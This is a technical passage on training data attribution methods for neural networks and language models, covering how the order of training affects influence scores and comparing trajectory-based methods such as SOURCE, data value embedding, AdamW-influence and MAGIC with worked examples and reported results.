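Ji and colleagues also find that when a sampler leaves the region where predictions are stable, it picks up fourth-order growth of the loss as well as curvature. The higher-order information that the Bayesian score is meant to capture may therefore come partly from networks that no longer behave like the trained one. To avoid this, they perturb one attention head or feedforward block at a time and keep the draws inside an explicit region where predictions stay the same.

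Theory gives another reason for the sampler to drift. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that, in the limit of small learning rates, SGLD moves towards parts of the solution set with more flat directions, and that the pull grows very strong close to them. The localising term opposes this pull, but if it is weak, it may not hold the sampler at a trained model with fewer flat directions.

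A user can check for both problems with little extra work. If the training loss at the sampled parameters differs substantially from the loss at the trained parameters, the scores probably describe networks other than the trained one. If the ranking is almost the same as that of the plain gradient product, the sampling has added computation without changing the results much.

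## Recognising when the order of training matters

EK-FAC, iterative solvers and samplers all compute a score at one set of parameters, usually the final ones, so the score cannot reflect when the model was trained on an example. This does not matter for a strongly convex loss trained to its minimum, because the minimum is the same whatever the order of the data. But large language models often train on each text only once and stop well short of a minimum, so a text used early can affect the final model very differently from one used late.

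### One score for every copy

Both gradients and the curvature matrix in the influence formula are computed at the final parameters, and the curvature matrix is an average over the training data, which does not depend on their order. The formula has no term for the step at which the model used the example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that two copies of the same text therefore get the same score, even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last.

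They tell the copies apart using trajectory-specific leave-one-out, a target that Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is the change in the final loss when one particular run is repeated with the example removed from a single step.

### Following one update to the end of training

Suppose example $z$ is one of the $B$ examples in the batch at step $s$. Leaving it out of that step cancels its share of the update, so the parameters afterwards differ from the original ones by

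$$\delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $\eta_s$ is the learning rate. From then on, both runs use the same batches. If the difference at step $t$ is a small $\delta_t$, the two batch gradients differ by about $H_t\delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. Each later step therefore multiplies the difference by $I-\eta_tH_t$, as in unrolled differentiation, which gives the product formula:

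$$\delta_T\approx(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{B}\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

The inner product of $\delta_T$ with the query's gradient at the final parameters predicts the change in the query. This prediction now depends on the step $s$ through the learning rate, the parameters at which the example's gradient is taken, and the number of factors that follow. The formula is still a first-order estimate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that its error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, so examples seen early in training are the hardest to score.

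With one parameter, constant curvature $\mu$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the push by $1-0.1\mu$. The table shows how much of a push remains, and what the pushes add up to if the example contributes a gradient of 1 at each of 50 steps.

| Curvature | Left after 10 steps | Left after 25 steps | Left after 50 steps | Sum over 50 steps | Inverse curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
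| 0.5 | 60% | 28% | 8% | 1.85 | 2 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 | undefined |
| −0.1 | 110% | 128% | 164% | 6.4 | −10 |

The sums come from the earlier formula for a finite run, $(1-(1-\eta\mu)^{50})/\mu$. When the curvature is positive and the learning rate is stable, the sum tends to $1/\mu$ as the number of steps grows. This is the one-dimensional case of the limit that Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved.

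An influence function therefore gives the total effect of an example that recurs throughout training, but not how much each step contributes. At a curvature of 0.5, the last ten steps contribute 43% of the sum and the first ten only 6%. At a curvature of $-0.1$, the first ten contribute 24% and the last ten 16%. With negative curvature, the sum also grows without limit, reaching 17 after 100 steps and 63 after 200. The inverse curvature has the wrong sign and stays at $-10$ however long training lasts.

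An example's effect also depends on what the later batches contain, because each $H_t$ is computed from the batch at that step. Wang, Song and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing seen early in training. If many similar texts follow, they add curvature along that text's gradient, so less of its effect on the parameters remains than if few follow.

### Growth that a Gauss-Newton matrix cannot show

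The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so with a small enough learning rate every factor $1-\eta\mu$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Multiplying by $I-\eta G$ then never lengthens a vector, even if the matrix changes from step to step. A push along a flat direction keeps its size, and any other push shrinks. Over the 50 steps in the table, a Gauss-Newton calculation could give a sum of at most 5 for any network, while the true sum at a curvature of $-0.1$ is 6.4. Under Gauss-Newton, a push can grow only if $\eta\mu$ is greater than 2, and it then changes sign at every step, unlike a push that grows because of negative curvature.

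The two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$ and target 1 shows when the order of training matters. Start it at $(0.1,0.1)$ and train with a learning rate of 0.1. Along $(1,1)$, the Hessian's eigenvalue is initially $-0.97$ and the Gauss-Newton matrix's is 0.02. The output rises slowly at first and then quickly. A small change to the starting weights along $(1,1)$ grows to 4.1 times its original size after 21 steps, when both weights have reached about 0.61. The curvature is positive by then, and the change shrinks to 4% of its original size by step 50. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian along the same path would predict that the change shrinks to 65% of its original size by step 21. That calculation would not show that an early example can strongly affect *when* this network learns, although it hardly changes the finished network.

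Wang, Song and colleagues compute influence with a Gauss-Newton approximation. For the language model Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile text corpus, they found that influence was high for examples seen in a very brief period at the start, low for much of the run, and gradually higher towards the end. The late rise fits the product formula, since fewer factors shrink the influence of late examples. The approximation excludes negative curvature, so it cannot have caused the early peak by amplifying influence. Large gradients at the start are a likelier cause.

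A training experiment supports the overall pattern. Choosing better batches only in the early and late periods, which together made up less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the early period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half that improvement.

### Influence at transitions in learning

Networks often learn in stages, with long periods of little progress and short periods of rapid change. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict that an example's influence can peak or change sign at the transitions between stages. They measure influence with the Bayesian influence function, which uses the covariance of sampled losses.

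The prediction comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian models whose data do not determine a unique set of parameters. After $n$ samples, the posterior favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of roughly $nL+\lambda\log n$. $L$ is the region's lowest average loss, and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a learning coefficient 5 higher. The posterior favours the simple solution until $0.01n$ exceeds $5\log n$, at about 4,200 samples, and then moves to the complex one.

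Near the switch, the posterior has substantial probability in both regions. Let $\pi$ be the probability of region $U$ and $1-\pi$ that of region $V$. For an example with loss $L$ and a query with loss $f$, the law of total covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,L)=\pi\,\mathrm{Cov}_U+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{Cov}_V+\pi(1-\pi)(\bar f_U-\bar f_V)(\bar L_U-\bar L_V),$$

where the bars denote averages within a region. The last term is largest when $\pi=0.5$. Suppose the covariance is $-0.1$ within each region, and moving from $U$ to $V$ lowers the example's loss by 1 and the query's loss by 2. At $\pi=0.99$ the total is $-0.08$, so the example is harmful. At $\pi=0.5$ it is $0.4$, so the example is helpful, and as $\pi$ approaches zero it becomes harmful again. (Lee and colleagues use the opposite sign, so their helpful examples have negative scores.)

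The first test of the prediction used a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight objects. Such a network separates animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, the same example became harmful to the sparrow. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the objects split. Retraining without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training gave a similar pattern.

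A second experiment removed the dog for 100 epochs, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning of the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most, which matched the influence curve. Lee and colleagues summed the loss differences within each window, so these results show how the dog affected learning during the window, but not how its absence would have changed the final network.

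The language-model evidence concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". In public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, influence between tokens in such patterns began to strengthen at about step 128, kept growing for some 30,000 steps, then fell. Influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful. Lee and colleagues also trained their own copy of the model, saving it every 100 steps, and found that influence between repeated sequences rose sharply just after the attention heads that perform induction began to form.

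In their most direct test of timing, they trained a transformer with three million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four during a single 500-step window. In the unmodified run, the induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed or disrupted their formation, while a window starting at step 2,000 made little difference. Windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 sped up formation, with heads appearing as early as step 5,000. All runs shared the same initialisation and data order, so the timing of the extra weight caused the differences. It is less clear how well the timings carry over to another seed. A fourfold weight is also a much larger change than the tiny ones influence scores describe.

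### How far the Bayesian account carries over

The experiments give good evidence that influence changes during training, but weaker evidence that Bayesian phase transitions cause the changes. In the linear network, Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings that best matched retraining, so the close agreement between the sampler and retraining is partly due to tuning. Conventional damped influence functions, computed at successive checkpoints with either the Hessian or the Gauss-Newton matrix, also showed a consistent trend.

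Gradient descent alone can produce such peaks. Each distinction that the linear network learns gains strength along an S-shaped curve, and removing an object can slightly shift that curve in time. The original and shifted curves differ most while they are rising and hardly at all once both have levelled off. In the two-weight network, the effect of an early push likewise grows during the rise and then fades. That network has no posterior moving between regions, and its slow start occurs near a saddle point, not a second minimum.

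Lee and colleagues name the link between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent as the main theoretical gap in their work. The 2023 Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, proposed as a way to close this gap, holds that each plateau in training corresponds to a region around a local minimum, and each transition between plateaus to a transition of the posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the hypothesis to derive qualitative, experimentally testable predictions about reinforcement learning. This use is reasonable, but it does not justify inferring the size or timing of a training transition from a posterior.

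A Bayesian posterior multiplies the likelihoods of all the samples, so it is the same whatever order they arrived in. The theory therefore explains why influence might depend on how much data the model has seen, but not why swapping two batches would matter. At any one checkpoint, the Bayesian score also gives two copies of a text the same value. A series of checkpoints shows when a type of example affects learning, but the product formula is still needed to find how much of that effect reaches the end of training.

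### Signs that order matters

The clearest sign that training order matters is that a model was pretrained on one dataset and fine-tuned on another. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, note that an influence function computed on the combined data assumes the final parameters are optimal for both datasets. Fine-tuning may have moved them away from values that suited the first. How much of a pretraining example's effect on the parameters survives depends on the fine-tuning curvature. After 50 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.1, about 8% of that effect remains in directions where the curvature is 0.5, but 95% remains where it is 0.01.

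Fine-tuning on two tasks in sequence raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Take one gradient step on task A and one on task B, both with learning rate $\eta$. The second gradient comes from slightly different parameters depending on which task went first. To leading order, the result of A then B minus that of B then A is

$$\eta^2(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B),$$

where $g$ and $H$ are each task's gradient and Hessian at the start. For example, let a single parameter start at 0, with a squared loss that pulls it towards 1 on task A and towards $-1$ on task B. With $\eta=0.1$, A then B ends at $-0.01$ and B then A ends at $0.01$, so the later task has slightly more effect.

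Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured this difference in nine transformers with 82 million to 7 billion parameters, each with a small trained adapter. They divided it by $\eta\lVert g_A+g_B\rVert$, the approximate size of the combined update. When the formula used the same batches as the actual updates, the median ratio of measured to predicted difference was 1.002. The learning rate at which the difference reached about a tenth of the combined update varied by three orders of magnitude between models and task pairs. For over a third of the combinations of model and task pair, order became important at step sizes where a first-order estimate still predicted each single update well, so accurate scores for individual updates don't show that their order is unimportant.

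The formula needs only two Hessian-vector products, so it can warn of an order effect with little computation, but it does not forecast the effect on task performance. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated it on one sample and tried to predict that effect with others, but the prediction failed. The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, so it would miss the order effect proportional to $\eta$, instead of $\eta^2$, that optimisers with memory, such as AdamW, can add.

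A curriculum presents training data in a deliberate sequence, such as easy examples before hard ones. If a whole group of examples belongs to one stage, influence scores that ignore training order can all be wrong in the same direction. Shuffling spreads each kind of example throughout the run, so these errors partly average out when the group's scores are added up.

A long plateau followed by rapid improvement on the query suggests negative curvature early in the run and influence that changes over time. If saved checkpoints are available, a user can score the same examples before, during and after the improvement. If an example's score changes sign, no single score describes its role throughout training. Lee and colleagues warn that when contributions are added up over the whole run, a helpful effect in one stage can cancel a harmful one in another. The total may still be right for the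 finished model but hide the example's effect in each stage.

### Learners whose actions produce later data

The product formula assumes that both runs see the same batches after the removal. This assumption fails when the model generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning or when a language model trains on its own graded answers. Changing one update then changes the model's later actions, and therefore the data it learns from.

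Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two questions that coincide for a fixed dataset. *Replay* reduces the weight of one interaction and passes the altered learner through the recorded data. *Intervention* keeps the history only up to that interaction and then lets the altered learner collect new data. If $c$ is a possible continuation, $q(c)$ its probability and $F(c)$ the learner's final performance after it, the two are related by

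$$\mathcal I_{\text{intervention}}=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal I_{\text{replay}}\big]+\sum_c\dot q(c)\,F(c),$$

where $\dot q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the interaction's weight.

The second term can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose two continuations are equally likely and lead to final performances of 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. Reducing the interaction's weight would raise performance by 0.02 in either case, so replay gives $+0.02$. But the change also lowers the probability of the better continuation from 0.5 to 0.4. The new average is $0.4\times0.82+0.6\times0.42=0.58$, so the true effect is $-0.02$.

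Rege proves that such a reversal can occur in a two-round bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain rewards. Rege's explanation, that a zero reward from the worse option steers the learner towards the better one, is less convincing because a zero reward leaves the learner unchanged under the update rule given for the paper's example bandit.

More replay cannot solve the problem in general, because it does not show how the environment would respond to a changed learner. Rege constructs environments that have different intervention effects but give the same replay results. For the original learner, the probability of any given continuation is also the same in all of them.

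Logged data can identify the intervention effect under stronger conditions:

- The learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, and its action probabilities are known.
- The rule for updating the learner is known.
- Any continuation that the altered learner could produce was also possible for the original learner.
- The final performance can be calculated from the distribution of logged data.

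Each recorded continuation's weight is then its probability under the altered learner's actions divided by its probability under the original learner's actions. A language model that answers prompts from a fixed list for a fixed grader meets the first condition if the training system records the probabilities of its answers, but the condition fails if the system selects new prompts in an unknown way that depends on the model's current state.

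Even when these conditions hold, the result describes the distribution of continuations from a given history, while an ordinary training run records only one continuation. The weights also multiply over all later rounds, so a few continuations can dominate the estimate when the training run is long.

Replay is more reliable when updates are small. Rege shows that if the learning rate $\eta$ is low enough and no action probability is close to zero or one, the gap between the average replay effect and the intervention effect is of order $\eta^2$. An update's direct effect is proportional to $\eta$, so for a fixed number of rounds the gap shrinks relative to this effect as $\eta$ falls. For larger updates, a compromise is to let the data respond to the altered learner for a limited number of rounds and use the original data-generating process after that. The error is the sum of the omitted later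 responses, and Rege gives a bound on it that can help users choose the number of rounds.

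## Computing influence along the training run

The product formula multiplies an example's gradient by one factor for every later step. Each factor contains the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch, so a direct implementation has to store the parameters from every step. As of 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no one who had carried out the full calculation on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Methods for larger models either simplify the curvature, so that one calculation can be reused for many queries, or keep it exact but need several training runs per query.

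### SOURCE: constant curvature within segments

SOURCE, which supplied the damping values for the ASTRA experiments, cuts training into a few segments and treats the average gradient, Hessian and learning rate as constant within each. Suppose segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps, learning rate $\eta_\ell$ and average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$, and the example's average gradient there is $\bar g_\ell$. Two quantities then describe the segment:

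$$\bar S_\ell=\exp(-\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell),\qquad \bar r_\ell=(I-\bar S_\ell)\,\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell.$$

The matrix $\bar S_\ell$ gives the fraction of an earlier parameter change that remains in each direction after segment $\ell$, and $\bar r_\ell$ is the change that the example adds during the segment. SOURCE multiplies each $\bar r_\ell$ by the $\bar S$ matrices of all later segments, adds the results and divides by $n$.

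Suppose a model trains on one dataset for 50 steps and then on a second for another 50, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same curvature throughout. In a direction of curvature 0.5, an example with a gradient of 1 contributes 1.84 if it belongs to the second dataset but only 0.15 if it belongs to the first. In a direction of curvature 0.01, it contributes 4.9 if it belongs to the second and 4.6 if it belongs to the first. The inverse curvature is 2 in the steep direction and 100 in the flat one, whichever dataset the example belongs to. It therefore misses the forgetting of the first dataset in the steep direction and overstates the effect about twentyfold in the flat one.

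SOURCE computes EK-FAC factors and training gradients at saved checkpoints and averages them within each segment. Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments, which takes six times as much computation as ordinary EK-FAC scores. One variant reduces this by averaging the parameters within each segment first, so the computation grows with the number of segments rather than the number of checkpoints.

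SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over possible batch orders, so two copies of a text in the same segment still get the same score. It also omits what EK-FAC omits, including negative curvature and the curvature between layers.

Bae, Lin and colleagues compared SOURCE with EK-FAC influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which adds up plain gradient products over several checkpoints. Their models ranged from a network with 560,000 parameters to GPT-2. To compute the LDS, they retrained each model several times on each of 100 random halves of the data. When each method used one original training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. When they averaged each method's scores over ten runs, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

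The more informative tests were those where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. In one, 30% of the data had corrupted targets or labels and training stopped after three epochs. SOURCE did best, and EK-FAC influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had beaten it on well-trained models. In another, a network was trained on images from several domains and then on images from a further domain, and the scores were used to predict how removing first-stage images would affect second-stage queries. In both kinds of test, SOURCE from a single run usually beat the other methods' ten-run averages. In the two-stage test the other methods had to treat the two datasets as one, so part of SOURCE's lead comes from using information about which stage each example belonged to.

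When Bae, Lin and colleagues removed only one example, every method's correlation with retraining fell sharply, including SOURCE's, probably because variation between seeds hides such a small effect.

### Data value embedding: a score for each use of an example

Wang, Song and colleagues developed data value embedding to estimate trajectory-specific leave-one-out, the effect of removing an example from one step of one particular run. The product formula depends on the query only through the query's gradient at the final parameters, so the method can compute everything else in advance and store it as one vector, the embedding. The score is the inner product of the embedding and that gradient, so a new query needs no further pass through training.

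To make the embeddings affordable, Wang, Song and colleagues replace each batch Hessian with the sum of the outer products of the examples' gradients. If $e_s(z)$ is the embedding of example $z$ from step $s$, the product formula becomes

$$e_s(z)=\eta_s\nabla L(z,\theta_s)-\eta_s\sum_{t>s}\ \sum_{z'\in B_t}\big(\nabla L(z',\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_s)\big)\,e_t(z'),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. The calculation runs backwards from the last step, where an embedding is just the learning rate times the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, an example in the last step has an embedding of 0.1. An example one step earlier with the same gradient gets $0.1-0.1\times1\times0.1=0.09$, because the later example partly overwrites its effect. If the two gradients were perpendicular, the earlier example would keep its full 0.1.

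The recursion requires each training example's gradient at the step that used the example, and each gradient has one entry per model parameter. Wang, Song and colleagues compute these gradients from quantities that ordinary backpropagation already produces, which avoids a separate backward pass for each example. Random projection reduces the gradients' dimension while roughly preserving the inner products in the formula.

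These outer products use the actual training labels, so they form the empirical Fisher matrix rather than the Gauss-Newton matrix. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The Gauss-Newton curvature with respect to the model's output is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$, but the squared gradient is $0.1^2=0.01$. If one label in ten belonged to the other class, its squared gradient would be 0.81, and the average would equal the curvature of 0.09. On training data that the model has memorised, every label matches the model's prediction, so the outer products here underestimate the curvature by a factor of nine.

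Wang, Song and colleagues also prove that the first-order error stays bounded however long training lasts, under assumptions that simplify real training. The proof requires the maximum learning rate to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the planned number of steps, so a run four times as long needs half the maximum learning rate. The bound therefore gives little reassurance about a long run at a fixed rate.

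Deng and colleagues tested this method, which they call SGD-influence, against retraining. They trained small networks for one epoch (78 steps) on about 5,000 MNIST images, then repeated the run without each of 200 randomly chosen images in turn. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the Spearman correlation for a small fully connected network was 0.97 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 0.94 at $10^{-4}$, 0.71 at $10^{-3}$ and 0.35 at $10^{-2}$. The correlation for a small convolutional network peaked at 0.81, at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and was about 0.6 at lower rates. Its peak may be lower because they used only a random subset of that network's parameters.

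### Following AdamW instead of SGD

Most language models are trained with AdamW, not the plain SGD that the formula assumes. Deng and colleagues call this a config-level error, which arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that ran. A wrong batch order or learning-rate schedule would also be a config-level error, but those can be corrected from training logs. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the calculation, such as the first-order expansion. System-level error, which they found to be small, comes from floating-point rounding and non-deterministic GPU operations. These also affect retraining.

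AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. After correcting both for starting at zero, which gives $\hat m$ and $\hat v$, it updates each parameter by

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t w)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},$$

where $w$ is the weight decay and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its absolute value, so each parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose one example supplies half of the gradient for some parameter. Removing it would halve the first SGD step, but it would leave the first AdamW step practically unchanged and act only later, through $m$ and $v$.

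Deng and colleagues propose AdamW-influence, which reduces the example's share of the batch gradient and jointly tracks the resulting changes in the parameters, $m$ and $v$. The recursion still runs backwards once and still approximates each batch Hessian with outer products. Its working matrix and computation per step are three times as large as for SGD-influence, but the stored embedding is the same size.

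Random projection no longer works, because AdamW rescales each parameter separately and a projection mixes the parameters together. Deng and colleagues instead restrict the calculation to a random subset of parameters. For the two language models, they average the scores from ten such subsets.

The table gives the Spearman correlation with retraining for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
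|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-4}$ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-4}$ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
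| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the formula to the optimiser raises the correlation in every row. The largest relative improvement, sixfold, is for the convolutional network at $10^{-3}$, where the correlation is still only 0.09. When Deng and colleagues trained with SGD instead, the ranking reversed. On the fully connected network at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.71 and AdamW-influence had 0.05. The gains therefore come from matching the formula to the optimiser, since neither formula is better in general.

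These runs were very short: 48 steps for the GPT-2 results in the table (512 text blocks in batches of 32 for three epochs) and 64 for the Llama results. With longer text blocks, doubling the number of blocks lengthened the GPT-2 run from 48 to 96 steps. The correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at $10^{-5}$.

### How the error grows

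The error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps make the linear approximation less accurate, and with the number of remaining steps, because the errors add up. When Deng and colleagues compared examples within the same batch, AdamW-influence ranked those from the last few steps almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tested.

After Deng and colleagues corrected for the optimiser, most of the remaining error was in the predicted parameter change. They attribute this to the first-order expansion, but their measurement cannot isolate that cause because it compares the true parameter change with the output of AdamW-influence, which also uses the outer-product curvature and a random selection of parameters. Computing the exact derivative on the same networks would separate these errors.

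They also derive an estimate of the error that needs no retraining. Let $\delta_t$ be the push on the parameters at step $t$ that AdamW-influence predicts for an example. For parameter $i$, the error that the linear approximation adds at that step has the approximate size

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{(H_t\delta_t)_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right).$$

The first term comes from changes in the Hessian as the parameters move, and the second comes from AdamW's squared gradients. The estimate sums these contributions over all steps, reusing quantities from the influence calculation, and needs one more Hessian-vector product per step. Both terms grow with the square of the distance an example pushes the parameters, so doubling that distance makes the error about four times as large, and about twice as large relative to the example's effect.

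Across 4,992 training images, the estimate had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in two small networks, each trained at two learning rates. Part of this correlation may reflect that examples with larger effects also have larger errors. The estimate ranks examples by the likely size of their error in parameter space, but it does not give a margin of error for a particular query. The simplified version that Deng and colleagues tested assumes that later steps neither shrink nor enlarge an error much, which may not hold in a long training run.

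The trade-off matters when scores are used to select training data. Deng and colleagues scored candidate examples by their predicted effect on the validation loss $K$ steps later and kept the best ones for the next update. The best value of $K$ for the fully connected network was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. When they fine-tuned Llama on half of the candidates, predicting two steps ahead gave a test perplexity of 1.89 (lower is better), compared with 1.96 for scores from a complete earlier run and 2.03 for short-range SGD-influence. Predicting further ahead did not make the scores more useful here.

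### MAGIC: the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative without approximating the curvature at all. They fix the initialisation and the batch order and use an algorithm called REPLAY, which differentiates the query through the run in reverse:

1. Start with the query's gradient at the end of training.
2. Load the previous batch and the training state before that step, including the optimiser's running averages.
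3. Compute how the query responds to the weight of each example in the batch, and add this to the example's score.
4. Differentiate through the update to get the query's gradient with respect to the earlier state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the start of training.

Automatic differentiation computes the exact curvature of each batch, including negative curvature and the curvature between layers. If an example appears in several epochs, its score is the sum over all its appearances.

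Storing every training state would take too much memory, so REPLAY keeps only on the order of $\log T$ states for a run of $T$ steps and recreates the others by repeating parts of the run. In practice, one query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each additional query takes the same amount again. For a single query on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC, but those methods take hardly any longer for a thousand queries than for one.

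| Method | Curvature | Main storage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | EK-FAC, averaged within segments | A few checkpoints | EK-FAC scores times the number of checkpoints |
| Data value embedding | Outer products of gradients at each step | A compressed gradient and an embedding for each use of an example | One backward recursion, then an inner product per example for each query |
| AdamW-influence | Outer products, followed through AdamW | The same, plus AdamW's running averages at each step | About three times the recursion for data value embedding |
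| MAGIC | Exact for every batch | On the order of $\log T$ training states | Three to five training runs for each query |

MAGIC also requires smooth training, which means that a small change in the data weights must not change the derivative much. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. For example, AdamW's square root can violate it, because the derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which has no upper limit as $v$ approaches zero. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ under the root limits the derivative to 500. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the influence computation after a few hundred training steps is often enough to make the rest of the run smooth, but the data from those first steps then get no scores.

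MAGIC was tested by removing random subsets of the training data and repeating the run with the same seed. With 1% removed, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions by training small adapters. The best competing method reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and on Gemma-2B the competitors did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right magnitude, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's were off by orders of magnitude.

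Part of this lead arises because MAGIC predicts the response of one particular run, which TRAK and EK-FAC do not aim to do. The LDS also fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. MAGIC's 0.96 is therefore not comparable with LDS values of around 0.5, like those for ASTRA, from tests that remove half of the data and average over seeds.

### Sharing the cost between queries

MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs per query, so scoring 50 test examples would take as much as 150 to 250 runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by starting REPLAY from a weighted sum of query gradients. Because differentiation is linear, the result is the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. With a budget of ten replays, the method computes ten such sums and estimates each query's scores as the closest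 combination of the ten results.

Finding the closest combination also requires the inner product of each query's unknown scores with each measurement. One forward pass of differentiation per replay gives these products for all queries at once. Ten replays for 50 queries would then take as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs, plus the ten forward passes.

The best combinations to measure depend on whether the goal is accurate scores or accurate rankings. Suppose one query has scores of length 10, and two others have identical scores of length 1 in a perpendicular direction. With only one replay, measuring the first query captures 100 of the total squared length of 102. Measuring the direction the other two share captures only 2, but it gives the right ranking for two of the three queries. Chen and colleagues therefore offer two algorithms. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves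 and gives more weight to queries with large gradients. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts about equally, as it does in the LDS.

On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each algorithm beat the existing alternatives on its own objective across a range of budgets. The derivation of SPELL assumes that MAGIC's exact scores would predict retraining well, and if they do not, there is no reason to expect a good approximation of them to do better.

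### A long run in which the scores overflow

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on models learning arithmetic. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts, verbal procedures and code. The arithmetic included multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying. They tested the models on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying. Each score estimated how removing a 512-token block of training text would change the loss on such problems.

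For a model with 86 million parameters, they ran MAGIC over all 30,518 training steps. The derivative that REPLAY carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the blocks ended up with scores that were infinite or undefined. The largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. Starting from 1, steady growth passes that limit after

$$\frac{\ln(3.4\times10^{38})}{\ln 1.004}\approx22{,}200\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\ln(3.4\times10^{38})}{\ln 1.005}\approx17{,}800$$

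steps. REPLAY works backwards from the end, so the overflow would affect the first 8,300 to 12,700 steps, or 27% to 42% of the run. This is close to the observed share, given that the derivative need not start at exactly 1. Over the whole run, it would grow by a factor of between $10^{53}$ and $10^{66}$.

SOURCE and data value embedding would not overflow in this way, because perturbations do not grow under their curvature matrices at ordinary learning rates. Finite scores from these methods are therefore not evidence that the true derivative is well behaved.

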